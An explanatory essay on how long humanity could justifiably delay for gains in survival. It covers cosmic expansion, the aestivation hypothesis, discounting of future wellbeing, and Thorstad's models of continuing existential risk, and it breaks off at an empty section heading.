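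This is probably the more realistic case. Ord's examples of moving ends include nuclear war, the early exhaustion of resources and a build-up of bureaucracy or decadence, all of which could destroy a civilisation while it lives on one planet. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord argues that settlements spread over many stars and galaxies would be much harder to destroy together. War or ideology could still spread between them at first, but after about 150 billion years the expansion of space will have cut off each group of galaxies, so a disaster in one can no longer reach the others. From then on, slow physical processes such as the death of stars and the decay of matter set each group's basic deadline. The longest futures are therefore the most likely to have fixed ends, and dividing by 1 − e makes the least difference where T is largest.

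### What the universe loses while people wait

A civilisation that lives on a finite stock of resources fits neither model exactly. Suppose each year's value is proportional to the resources used that year. If unused resources keep perfectly, waiting changes when the civilisation uses its stock but not how much value it gets in total. Delay reduces that total only if some of the stock disappears before anyone can use it. If a fraction r disappears each year, the break-even delay is about q / r.

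In an April 2013 blog post, Paul Christiano used the age of the universe to argue that r is no more than roughly one part in 10 billion a year. If cosmic processes destroyed one part in 100 million each year, practically nothing would remain after 10 billion years. The sky is still full of stars, so a process that fast would have to have started very recently, and it would be a strange coincidence for humanity to appear just then.

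An argument of this kind only sets an expectation, which measurements could overturn. The EA Forum page on astronomical waste reports that the observed rates at which the universe expands and uses up its fuel seem to agree with it. Ord checks it in more detail. Galaxies beyond a certain distance recede so fast that not even light sent from here today could ever reach them. That distance is now about 16.5 billion light years, and some 20 billion galaxies lie within it. After allowing for the stretching of space, the radius shrinks by about one light year every year, so the volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion annually.

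That is twice Christiano's figure, which is close for such a rough bound. It means losing about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. But losing 1 per cent of the total takes 50 million years, so a 1 per cent gain in the chance of survival would justify a delay of that length.

The first two columns of the table give Ord's estimates. The third gives the proportional gain in survival that would make up for the loss, if value is proportional to the number of galaxies.

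| Delay in setting out | Reachable galaxies lost | Gain in survival needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02 per cent | 0.02 per cent |
| 10 million years | 0.2 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 100 million years | 2 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 1 billion years | 20 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 10 billion years | 80 per cent | 400 per cent |

A gain of 400 per cent multiplies the chance of survival by five, which is possible only if that chance started at 20 per cent or less, so nobody who already expects to survive could justify waiting 10 billion years.

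Ord observes that better quality or faster travel, like greater safety, could make up for a delay. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved what the civilisation achieved in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. Speed is especially valuable because the reachable volume grows with the cube of the speed. Raising the top speed of spacecraft from 10 to 11 per cent of the speed of light would add a third to the number of galaxies within reach, enough to outweigh a delay of more than a billion years.

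The shrinking of the reachable universe also limits how much a longer future strengthens the case for caution. Suppose that a civilisation's value depends on both how many galaxies it holds and how many years, T, it has left before a fixed end. A year's delay then uses up a share 1/T of its time and puts a share r of its galaxies out of reach, so the break-even delay for a gain q in survival is about q / (1/T + r). With Ord's rate and a 1 per cent gain in survival, the break-even delay is 8.3 million years for a future of a billion years and 49.8 million for a future of a trillion. It never exceeds 50 million years, and lengthening the future adds very little to it once T is well above 5 billion years.

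A civilisation that never leaves the Local Group doesn't face this limit, because gravity holds the Milky Way and the group's other 54 galaxies together despite the expansion of space. The simple q × T still applies, and a trillion-year future would justify a delay of 10 billion years for the same gain.

All these figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the energy that drives the accelerating expansion stays constant. Ord says this isn't settled science. If the acceleration turned out to be a measurement error, for instance, the limits he describes might not exist. The figures also leave out competition. If other civilisations are spreading through space, they may take the galaxies a society hoped to reach while it waits, and it could lose far more than one part in 5 billion a year.

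### Saving energy for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argued in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that an advanced civilisation would do better to wait for the universe to cool, even after it had settled many galaxies. To explain why astronomers have found no signs of aliens, they proposed that old civilisations have already gathered their resources and are waiting. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through a hot summer.

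The argument relies on Landauer's principle, a physical limit on the energy efficiency of computing. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, proportional to the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the waste heat. The radiation filling space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. As space expands, it will cool towards a floor of about 3 × 10^−30 degrees, which it will reach in roughly 1.4 trillion years. A given amount of energy could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. Sandberg and his co-authors calculate that the Earth's mass, converted to energy at that time, would support more computing than the whole observable universe would if it were converted now.

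A civilisation could use less energy by running reversible computers, which in principle need not erase anything as they calculate. But it would still have to erase information to correct errors and clear its memory, so it could not escape the limit completely. It would also lose little by leaving the stars alone in the meantime, provided it could eventually convert their remaining mass into energy, because a typical star radiates away only about 0.07 per cent of its mass during its life.

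The hypothesis also depends on demanding assumptions about motives and politics. The civilisation must want something that computing can supply, such as knowledge or a large number of happy simulated minds. It must be patient, and it must stop its own members and outsiders from using the resources early. Sandberg and colleagues argue that nearly all goals benefit from more information processing, and that a civilisation able to pause itself might not even experience the wait. They also explain that it wouldn't wait for ever, because waiting saves nothing more once the temperature reaches its floor. In practice the savings might end after about 270 billion years, when quantum effects rather than heat begin to limit how reliably computers can store information.

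If the hypothesis is right, reaching galaxies later need not mean using them later, although the simple formula treats the two delays as one. A civilisation that plans to start computing in a trillion years can reach its galaxies a million years late and still start on time. It loses about one in 5,000 of the galaxies but has just as long to use the rest.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the physical argument. Sandberg and his co-authors assume that a computer must dump its waste heat into the background radiation, so the radiation's temperature determines how much energy computing takes. But today's universe is full of objects that have not yet reached the same temperature, and these can absorb the disorder that computing creates. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one could erase bits until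 their temperatures were equal. The number of bits it could erase depends on how far the objects are from equilibrium, not on the temperature of the background radiation.

On this view, a civilisation gains nothing by waiting until it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every such difference. The cooling of the universe gives it an additional reason to take control of as much matter as possible. Bennett and colleagues also admit that their model simplifies the expanding universe, and that a more realistic one might undermine both their conclusions and those they criticise. Ord raises a more practical doubt, that nobody may ever be able to build hardware that works reliably at such low temperatures.

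The value of each galaxy could differ by a factor of up to 10^30, depending on which side is right about the physics. But a civilisation that sets out later would get the same benefit from every galaxy it still reached, so the factor multiplies both the value of survival and the loss from delay. Either way, a civilisation that lives on stored resources should accept a delay of about 50 million years for a 1 per cent gain in survival.

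## What does discounting do to the case for caution?

Delays of 10 million or 50 million years are acceptable only if a year of wellbeing in the far future counts for as much as a year of wellbeing now. But economists usually discount later costs and benefits, giving them less weight the later they come. At 3 per cent a year, a benefit that arrives in a century has about a twentieth of the weight it would have today.

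### Discounting money and discounting wellbeing

Most discounting concerns money, and Ord accepts two reasons for it. Someone who pays early loses the interest the money could have earned. And people who receive money later will probably be richer, so each pound will add less to their wellbeing. Neither reason applies to the value curve, because its height already measures value.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2024), in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, set out the standard formula, which economists trace to the work of Frank Ramsey in 1928:

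r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for consumption, g is the rate of economic growth, and η measures how fast an extra pound loses value as people grow richer. The discount rate for wellbeing itself is δ, the only one of these terms that affects the value curve. If g is 2 per cent, η is 1 and δ is 0.1 per cent, then r is 2.1 per cent. At these rates, £100 paid in a century's time is worth about £12.50 today, but a year of happy life then still has 90 per cent of the weight of one now.

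People may set δ above zero because of pure time preference, which gives wellbeing less weight merely because it comes later, or because there might be nobody left to benefit. In his review of climate change, the economist Nicholas Stern relied only on the second reason. He assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, which adds up to almost 10 per cent over a century. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that if people faced this risk today, they would be more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. They also explain that only background risk belongs in the discount rate. If a decision itself changes the risk, we should count everything that extinction would take away.

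Ord prefers to leave risk out of the curve and give each possible future its own probability, which allows the risk to rise, fall or depend on what people do. But a constant risk reduces the expected value of later years exactly as time preference does.

Some economists discount because an endless future would otherwise have infinite value, making policies impossible to compare. Bostrom concedes in a note that utilitarians might have to compromise on discounting if their actions could affect infinitely many people. Ord avoids the problem by considering only futures that end. He adds that a constant discount rate doesn't always solve it, since value might grow exponentially.

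### Effective duration

Suppose a society reaches a plateau almost at once and stays there for a very long time. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the first year on the plateau has nearly its full weight, the hundredth has about 37 per cent, and the five-hundredth has less than 1 per cent. All the years on the plateau are together worth about as much as 100 years at full weight, and making the plateau longer would add almost nothing. In general, a long, steady stream of value has an effective duration of 1/δ years, where δ is the annual discount rate.

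A proportional gain in survival, q, is therefore worth q × v_end / δ. Each year of delay costs v_end − v_0, because the society spends a year at today's level when it could have been on the plateau. Dividing the gain by the cost gives:

break-even delay = (q / δ) / (1 − v_0 / v_end)

This is the earlier formula with 1/δ in place of T, and the quality of the future still cancels out. The results below are for a future far better than the present and a 1 per cent gain in survival.

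| Discount rate per year | Effective duration | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 33 years | 4 months |
| 1 per cent | 100 years | 1 year |
| 0.1 per cent | 1,000 years | 10 years |
| One in a billion | 1 billion years | 10 million years |

The table assumes that the future lasts much longer than its effective duration. If the future ended after a billion years, the break-even delay in the last row would be about 6.3 million years. In the other rows, the break-even delay is the same whether the future lasts a million years or a trillion.

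Discounting reverses the conclusion in the earlier hypothetical case, where value soon rises from 1 unit a year to 10 and stays there for 1,000 years. Without discounting, a 1.25 per cent gain in survival justified a delay of 13.9 years. With a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the same gain justifies a delay of only 1.4 years.

Discounting also removes most of the difference between a fixed end and a moving one. Without discounting, a ten-year delay with a moving end adds 10 units in the invented case. With discounting at 1 per cent a year, the same delay loses about 86 units, because the ten good years the society still gets at the end are a thousand years away and count for almost nothing.

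If value grows exponentially until the end, however, the discount rate makes no difference. A year's delay still makes every later year worse by the same percentage, whatever weight those years have, so the break-even delay remains q / g.

### How much discounting Bostrom's argument can bear

Bostrom wrote that his conclusion could still hold if future goods were discounted somewhat. At that point he was discussing how much is lost when settlement is delayed, and had not yet compared speed with safety.

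The claim is right about the loss if the discount rate is low. Suppose settlement begins in 1,000 years. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the ten trillion lives lost through one second of delay still count as much as hundreds of millions of lives today. At 3 per cent, they count as much as about one.

The argument for safety over speed is more sensitive to the discount rate, even for the delays of years or decades that Bostrom considered realistic. At a discount rate of 0.1 per cent a year, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by more than 1 per cent, for example from 80 to 81 per cent, which a cautious policy might well achieve. At 3 per cent a year, the same delay would have to raise the chance of survival by about 35 per cent, for example from 60 to 81 per cent.

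With a low enough discount rate, safety can still matter more than the delays people could actually cause. But the figure of 10 million years requires a rate of about one in a billion, and even Stern's rate of 0.1 per cent reduces it to about 10 years. Bostrom's stronger claim, that the slightest effect on survival outweighs any realistic effect on timing, is false at any rate economists ordinarily use.

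### The case against pure time preference

A person's pain is no less bad for them because they live in a later century. Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination. The economist Arthur Pigou had already blamed it on poor foresight, and argued that the state should give future people's interests some protection. Ord agrees with them, with the economist Roy Harrod, and with what he describes as the consensus of moral philosophers.

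Ord also questions whether people have this preference for earlier benefits in the cases that matter here. Someone who takes one treat now over two later may simply lack willpower. Ord cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when they choose between benefits to others, such as their children or future generations.

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, notes that under a constant discount rate, a cataclysm four centuries from now should matter much less than one three centuries from now, though almost nobody feels that way about events so far off. At 3 per cent a year, the later cataclysm has only a twentieth of the weight of the earlier one.

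The best reply is that we can think people matter equally without caring about them equally. Beard and Kaczmarek agree that it would be absurd to call present wellbeing better than future wellbeing. But parents may care most about their own children without thinking other children matter less, and people's position in time might likewise give them reason to care more about those living now. Ramsey himself may have been sympathetic to this view, since he wrote in another work that he saw the world in perspective, with human beings in the foreground, and that the far future had almost no present value.

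The economist Kenneth Arrow argued against counting all generations equally. In his example, only the first generation can make an investment, and each unit it gives up produces a small benefit for every later generation, without end. If all generations count equally, the total benefit outweighs almost any sacrifice, so the first generation should give up nearly everything it has. Arrow thought it unacceptable to demand this much of the people who happen to live first.

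### Beard and Kaczmarek's defence

Beard and Kaczmarek try to unite several grounds for caring less about the future, one of which is equality. Later people will probably be better off, so a society that gives priority to the worse off has a reason to favour the present. Economists often express this concern through η, but Stern and his colleague Chris Taylor showed how extreme the results can be. With an η of 3, a pound is worth 125 times as much to one person as to someone with five times the resources, so a transfer to the poorer person would be worthwhile even if more than 99 per cent of the money were lost on the way. Beard and Kaczmarek think that η should be a matter of measurement and that concern for equality belongs in δ.

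On a plateau, though, this reason hardly affects the acceptable delay. If everyone living there is equally well off, priority for the worse off reduces the value of every later year by the same proportion, without making the millionth year count for less than the thousandth. The reduction therefore cancels out when we calculate the acceptable delay, just as the plateau's level of goodness does.

Kinship is another ground for discounting. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen suggests that people alive today may care more about their children than about more distant descendants. He acknowledges that this partiality is based on kinship rather than on time.

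The philosopher Harry Lloyd proposes a different special tie. He imagines Betty, who is trapped in a bunker and can stop only one of two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other a town of 6,000 in seventy years. A pure time preference above about 0.26 per cent a year would favour saving the smaller town. Lloyd argues that Betty owes more to people alive now because they can affect more of the same future events as she can, and so share more of her moral burden.

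Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that sharing a burden creates such a duty, but they build on the fact that causes work only forwards in time. They compare time to a one-way tunnel from one collapsed mineshaft, A, to another, B. Rescuers in A can help trapped miners in either shaft, while rescuers in B can help only those in B. If every rescuer cared equally about everyone, the miners in B would receive more care in total. Rescuers in A should therefore give priority to the miners in their own shaft. Similarly, people today should give some priority to one another, because later generations can also help the people of the future.

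Beard and Kaczmarek are also concerned about fairness. Acting early is often the cheapest way to help future people, but they deny that this alone obliges people today to carry the whole burden. They suggest that a sacrifice is fair to ask for if its benefits exceed its costs by more than the long-term interest rate.

However, the mineshaft argument gives present people more responsibility for preventing extinction, because no one else can do it. Later generations can dig a canal or cure a disease if people today fail to, but they cannot prevent a catastrophe that happened before they were born. Beard and Kaczmarek also leave an objection unanswered. If a crystal ball showed that future people who could help others would not do so, it is unclear why present people should still leave the task to them. Their grounds support different weights for different kinds of benefit, which are hard to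 turn into a single discount rate for everything.

They think that time preference only slightly weakens the duty to prevent existential catastrophe, and that it makes this duty far more important than maximising the sum of future wellbeing. But a constant discount rate weakens the duty more than slightly. At 1 per cent a year, a plateau of a billion years is worth about as much as 100 undiscounted years. That is still a great deal to lose, but safety no longer has an overwhelming advantage over speed.

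Their conclusion is stronger if the improvement is far off. Suppose value stays at 1 unit a year for 500 years and then rises to 10, and the discount rate is 1 per cent. About 94 per cent of the discounted value then comes from the first 500 years. Those years depend on survival, while a delay only postpones the later improvement. A 1 per cent gain in survival would therefore justify a delay of about 19 years, compared with 1.1 years if the improvement came at once. But if the later level were a million times today's, it would outweigh the first 500 years despite the discounting, and the acceptable delay would fall to about a year.

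### When nobody knows the right rate

Someone may be unsure whether to discount wellbeing or how high the background risk is. Weitzman considered a similar uncertainty about interest rates, which depend on growth and technology that nobody can foresee. He argued that we should average the discount factors, meaning the weights that each rate gives to a particular year, and showed that it is a mistake to average the rates themselves.

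Suppose that the rate is equally likely to be 3 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

| Years from now | Weight at 3 per cent | Weight at 0.1 per cent | Average weight | Single rate that gives this weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.4 per cent |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.74 per cent |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.17 per cent |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 0.00005 | 0.00002 | 0.11 per cent |

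After 1,000 years, the possibility of a 3 per cent rate adds almost nothing to the average weight, which is then about half the weight at 0.1 per cent. From then on, the average shrinks at very nearly 0.1 per cent a year. Weitzman proved more generally that the rate for the far future approaches the lowest possible rate.

Averaging the two discount rates gives 1.55 per cent, which would justify a delay of about eight months for a 1 per cent gain in survival. Averaging the discount weights instead justifies a delay of more than five years for the same gain.

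Very low rates have a much larger effect. If someone is 99 per cent confident in a rate of 1 per cent but sees a 1 per cent chance that the right rate is one in a billion, the break-even delay returns to almost 10 million years. At a rate of 1 per cent, even an endless delay loses the value of no more than 100 years of the better future, so nearly all the value at stake comes from the possibility that the rate is tiny.

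*Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* finds that, in a model of climate damage, expected discounted harm grows without bound if the rate of pure time preference, δ, is uncertain and might be close to zero. The average of 1/δ can be infinite even if δ is almost certainly above zero.

But the justified delay depends on how much probability we give to very low discount rates. If every rate between zero and 1 per cent is equally likely, a future of a billion years has an effective duration of about 1,700 years, and a 1 per cent gain in survival justifies a delay of about 17 years. For someone who gives a definite 1 per cent chance to a rate of one in a billion, the justified delay is more than half a million times as long.

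The averaging also holds the value of a year today fixed. This is reasonable when the uncertainty is about whether people will survive, because the weights are then probabilities, but it is more questionable when the uncertainty is about ethics. If we instead held the value of a year in the far future fixed and asked how much more a present year was worth, the highest rate would dominate the average. The ethical theories themselves don't determine which comparison to use.

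### A worked case: the returns to science

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, shows how the discount rate can affect a practical decision. He asks whether speeding up science is good if new discoveries will let people engineer deadly viruses. In his model, pausing science for a year sacrifices some growth in income and health, but it also delays the start of the dangerous period by a year. The period ends when something transforms society, such as advanced AI, and a pause doesn't affect when that happens, so pausing makes the dangerous period a year shorter.

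Clancy took his estimates of the danger from a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a strong record in short-term forecasting, and the rest were specialists in the subject. He measured the value of the future after the transformation in population-years, each equal to the wellbeing of everyone alive today over one year. A pause is better than carrying on if that future is worth more than the break-even value in the table.

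| Source of the forecast | Extinction risk per year | Break-even value of the future | Discount rate that gives this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.02286 per cent | 95 population-years | 1.4 per cent |
| Superforecasters | 0.00016 per cent | 18,967 population-years | 0.05 per cent |

These results come from Clancy's more realistic model of health. In a simpler model, where science has larger and longer-lasting benefits for health, the break-even values are 472 and 90,964 population-years.

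The values are higher than one divided by the discount rate because Clancy assumes that incomes keep growing by 1 per cent a year, which adds a little to wellbeing each year. At the lower discount rate, this growth accounts for about nine-tenths of the total. Without it, the total would be only about 1,850 population-years.

Clancy compares his rates with the 1.1 per cent that US government guidance recommended in 2023 for the longest-run effects, and with the 0.2 per cent in an earlier study of research and development. On his assumptions, the future is worth roughly 130 population-years at the first of these rates and 1,750 at the second. Both figures are above the specialists' threshold and far below the superforecasters', so a pause would be better if the specialists are right, and science should continue if the superforecasters are. At 3 per cent, science should continue whichever group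 is right. With no discounting, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the galaxy would be worth over a million population-years, and a pause would be better on either forecast.

Clancy favours faster science. He gives the superforecasters a 3 in 4 chance of being right. He also thinks the dangerous discoveries may already have been made, or that science may help to end the danger. Together, these judgements leave about a 6 per cent chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction. He admits the losses in those cases could still outweigh the gains in all the others, but he is reluctant to rely on a model so far from historical experience. He recommends pursuing both faster science and lower risk, as separate aims.

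### Would anyone accept a pause of 10 million years?

Many people will doubt the argument for a 10-million-year pause even before they consider a discount rate. The pause would last more than 30 times as long as humanity has existed, and some 400,000 generations would live at today's level to gain one percentage point of safety. If nobody would accept that trade, perhaps we should not take the argument for it literally.

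Part of the disbelief comes from doubt that such a pause is possible. No institution has lasted even 10,000 years, and people would face dangers throughout the pause that the simple formula leaves out. These are good reasons not to recommend the pause, but they don't show that the exchange would be bad if it were available.

The pause also looks less strange as a proportion than as an absolute number. A patient who expects to live another 40 years might well delay a return to normal life by nearly five months, or 1 per cent of that time, to raise the chance of surviving an operation by one percentage point. The comparison is imperfect because the patient who waits also gets the benefit, while the generations who live through a pause would never see the better future. Anyone who finds the pause unfair for this reason is objecting to how benefits and burdens are distributed, which a discount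 rate doesn't express.

A more modest proposal is to treat future people as equally important in principle but discount for practical reasons. Clancy suggests that a discount rate might reflect how little we know about the value of the very distant future. At 0.1 per cent a year, the acceptable delay for a 1 per cent gain in survival becomes ten years, which sounds much more reasonable.

But a constant rate causes worse problems elsewhere. At 1 per cent a year, a single death today outweighs the deaths of 8 billion people 2,300 years from now, even if we know for certain that our choice will cause them. At 0.1 per cent, one death today counts as much as about 22,000 deaths in 10,000 years. Ignorance cannot justify these weights when the consequences are known. If the worry is that predictions become unreliable, it would be better to estimate how quickly they do so for each kind of effect,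 since extinction is permanent while the effects of most policies fade or become impossible to trace.

The rate could instead be high for the next few centuries, while the world is changing quickly, and fall to zero once society has settled into a lasting state. This avoids the worst results, but a few centuries of discounting hardly change the break-even delay. If the rate is 1 per cent for 200 years and zero afterwards, every later year has about 14 per cent of its full weight. That weight applies to nearly all the years that a very long pause would lose and nearly all the years that survival would gain, so it cancels out and the break-even delay is still about 10 million years. At 1 per cent a year, the discounting would have to last for more than a thousand years to shorten the delay substantially, and 1,200 years of it would reduce the delay to about a century. Ignorance about the next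 few centuries doesn't justify discounting for that long, though a permanent risk of extinction would.

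## What is it worth to survive the present danger if danger continues?

A future can last a billion years only if humanity survives every century of it. Physical limits such as the death of the stars set how long a civilisation could last, but the length we should expect also depends on the risk in each later century. If that risk stays high, humanity will probably die out long before it reaches those limits, even if it survives the present danger.

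Suppose humanity has a 20 per cent chance of dying out in each century. Its chance of surviving two centuries is then 64 per cent, falling to about 11 per cent for ten centuries and about one in 5 billion for a hundred.

### The Simple Model

David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, starts from what he calls the Simple Model, which he takes from Ord. Every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity survives it, and nothing after extinction has any value. The expected value of the future, V, is therefore:

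V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

Each term is (1 − r) times the one before, so everything after the first term adds up to V(1 − r). That gives V = v(1 − r) + V(1 − r), and solving for V gives:

V = v(1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries at today's level. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999 centuries. The model has no final date, so risk alone limits the future's expected length, much as a discount rate limits its effective duration.

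Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave all later risks as they were. Their chance of survival rises by f × r. If they survive, they get this century, worth v, and then a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together make v/r. Multiplying the two gives:

value of the reduction = f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether that risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. Even removing it completely is worth only one century, raising the value of the future from four centuries to five at 20 per cent and from 49 to 50 at 2 per cent. A higher risk leaves more to remove but also makes the future after this century less valuable, and the two effects cancel out.

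Thorstad also considers the objection that halving a large risk is probably harder than halving a small one. If we measure reductions in percentage points instead, each point is worth less when the continuing risk is high. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth five years at today's level if the risk is 20 per cent, and 50 years if it is 2 per cent.

Many people who give priority to reducing existential risk also think the risk is very high. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at an Oxford conference in 2008 gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for extinction. Thorstad argues that if such risks continue, they weaken the claim that reducing them has astronomical value. An action that cut this century's risk by a trillionth of its current level would be worth a trillionth of a century of human life. With 8 billion people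 alive, that is about ten months of one person's life, and lifting a few people out of poverty might do more good.

Longer-lasting reductions in risk help less than one might expect. Removing all risk for the next ten centuries is worth ten centuries. Cutting the risk in every future century from 20 to 18 per cent is worth about 56 years, and cutting it to 2 per cent is worth 45 centuries.

### Reaching safety

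The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. According to the time of perils hypothesis, risk is high now and will remain so for a few centuries, but will then fall and stay low.

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every later one. In the Simple Model, the future from the next century on is worth 9,999 centuries if humanity reaches it. Adding the present century makes 10,000. Humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, so the future is worth 8,000 centuries today. Removing this century's risk would add the other 2,000.

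If the danger lasts ten centuries, humanity has an 11 per cent chance of reaching safety. The future is then worth about 1,080 centuries, and removing this century's risk adds about 270 centuries.

| How long the 20 per cent risk lasts | Value of the future, in centuries | Gain from removing this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| One century | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Ten centuries | 1,080 | 270 |
| For ever | 4 | 1 |

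In every row, removing the risk raises the chance of surviving this century from 80 to 100 per cent. That is a proportional gain, q, of 25 per cent, so it raises the future's value by a quarter. The gains differ by a factor of 2,000 only because the future's expected length differs by that factor.

Thorstad calculates the value of a smaller reduction in risk, from 20 to 18 per cent in the present century, for different lengths of the dangerous period and different levels of later risk. He expresses the results in centuries at today's level of value.

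| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 per cent | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 per cent | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Reducing the present danger is worth a great deal only if that danger is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so she should spend a lot on staying alive. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever he does, so he would do better to make his remaining days pleasant.

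### If later centuries are better

The Simple Model gives every century the same value, although later centuries may have more people or better lives. Thorstad therefore lets value grow while the risk stays constant. With linear growth, the tenth century is ten times as valuable as the first. With quadratic growth, it is a hundred times as valuable. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

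- f × v / r with linear growth
- f × v × (2 − r) / r² with quadratic growth.

The table gives the value of a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk, again measured in centuries at today's level. It includes the cubic growth that might come from settling space in all directions.

| Growth in value | 20 per cent risk per century | 2 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
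| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Growth always makes survival more valuable, but the increase is much larger when risk is low. A society with a 20 per cent risk per century will probably die out before its best centuries arrive. The same proportional cut in risk is 100 times as valuable at a risk of 0.2 per cent as at 20 per cent with linear growth, and about 11,000 times as valuable with quadratic growth.

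Thorstad doubts that cubic growth will last. Demographers expect the population to shrink, and cubic growth would require settlers to keep setting out in every direction for many centuries. If settlement started late, a society at high risk would have little chance of surviving long enough to benefit.

Growth strengthens the case for spending money on survival instead of on people alive today, the comparison that interests Thorstad, but it strengthens the case for waiting much less. Suppose a delay postpones every later stage by a century and leaves the risk in each century unchanged. Humanity then has to survive an extra century to reach each stage, so the stages lose a share r of their total expected value, whether they are equally good or steadily improving. If today's level is negligible compared with later ones, the break-even delay is q / r centuries, where q is the proportional increase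 in the chance of surviving this century. At a constant 20 per cent risk, raising that chance from 80 to 81 per cent justifies a delay of about six years.

### Mistakes in published estimates

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that leading estimates exaggerate the value of reducing risk, often by several orders of magnitude.

One mistake concerns cumulative risk, the chance that humanity dies out at any time over a long period. In 2013 Bostrom imagined Earth supporting a billion people at a time for a billion years, or 10^16 future lives. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that this is true only if the reduction is in cumulative risk, over which people today have little control. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance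 of lasting a billion years, the risk in each century would have to be below two in a million.

The value of reducing this century's risk depends on how dangerous later centuries are. If the danger ends with this century, the same tiny reduction saves about 100 million lives in expectation. If a 20 per cent risk continues for ever, it saves about 50 lives.

Thorstad's second example is a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1 per cent. They assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. In one of their models, each year of life saved costs $18 to $50. But the calculation leaves out every other way humanity might die out during those million years. With a total risk of 20 per cent per century, Thorstad puts the cost at $7,100 to $20,000. If the spending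 reduces biological risk only in the present century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000.

The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100. Even if the total risk is only 1 per cent per century, the one-century reduction costs $1,800 to $5,000 for each year of life saved. These results depend heavily on how likely a biological catastrophe is. With Millett and Snyder-Beattie's highest estimate, a year of life would cost as little as $250 at a total risk of 20 per cent.

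The third mistake is to assume that people will fill whatever space they have. Demographers expect the population to peak at no more than 11 or 12 billion by 2100 and then decline. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if women have 1.66 children each on average, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. William MacAskill's illustration of a long future on Earth includes 50 million billion people. Thorstad accepts that the demographic projections may be wrong, but he doubts that subgroups with high birth rates or easier child-rearing will reverse the fall in birth rates, because neither has stopped it so far.

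If the population keeps shrinking, someone who adds up wellbeing across people should give little weight to the future's length, since the later centuries will contain hardly anyone. The projections therefore weaken the case for spending on safety instead of on present needs. They don't favour speed over safety, though, because a delay would also lose very little.

### How long a reduction lasts

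A law or a safety programme may reduce risk for only a few years. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán extends the Simple Model by measuring time in years instead of centuries and by varying how long a reduction lasts, which he calls its persistence.

In his worked example, humanity faces an extinction risk of about 0.22 per cent a year for the next century, or 20 per cent over the century. The risk then falls to 0.01 per cent a year, and the universe ends after 10,000 years. If every year has the same value, the future is worth about 5,117 years. Halving the risk for the next five years adds 28.6 years.

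Muñoz Morán also considers a much smaller action, which cuts each year's risk by one part in 10,000. The table converts his results into days at the world's present level of value.

| How long the reduction lasts | If the risk stays high for ever | If the danger passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.2 days | 3 days |
| 50 years | 1.7 days | 32 days |
| 500 years | 11 days | 76 days |

If the danger passes, a reduction in risk that lasts 50 years is worth ten times as much as one that lasts five. Extending it to 500 years only slightly more than doubles its value, because most of the danger is over by then. Muñoz Morán suspects that few reductions last longer than 50 years. Politics and technology change, and someone else might have taken the same step later. If others would have acted five years later, the first person to act gets credit for only those five years.

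The assumed pattern of growth matters far more than persistence. If value grows with the cube of time and the danger passes, the five-year reduction is worth about 55,000 years instead of three days. A second dangerous period later lowers most of the results by only about a fifth.

### Reasons to doubt that the danger will pass

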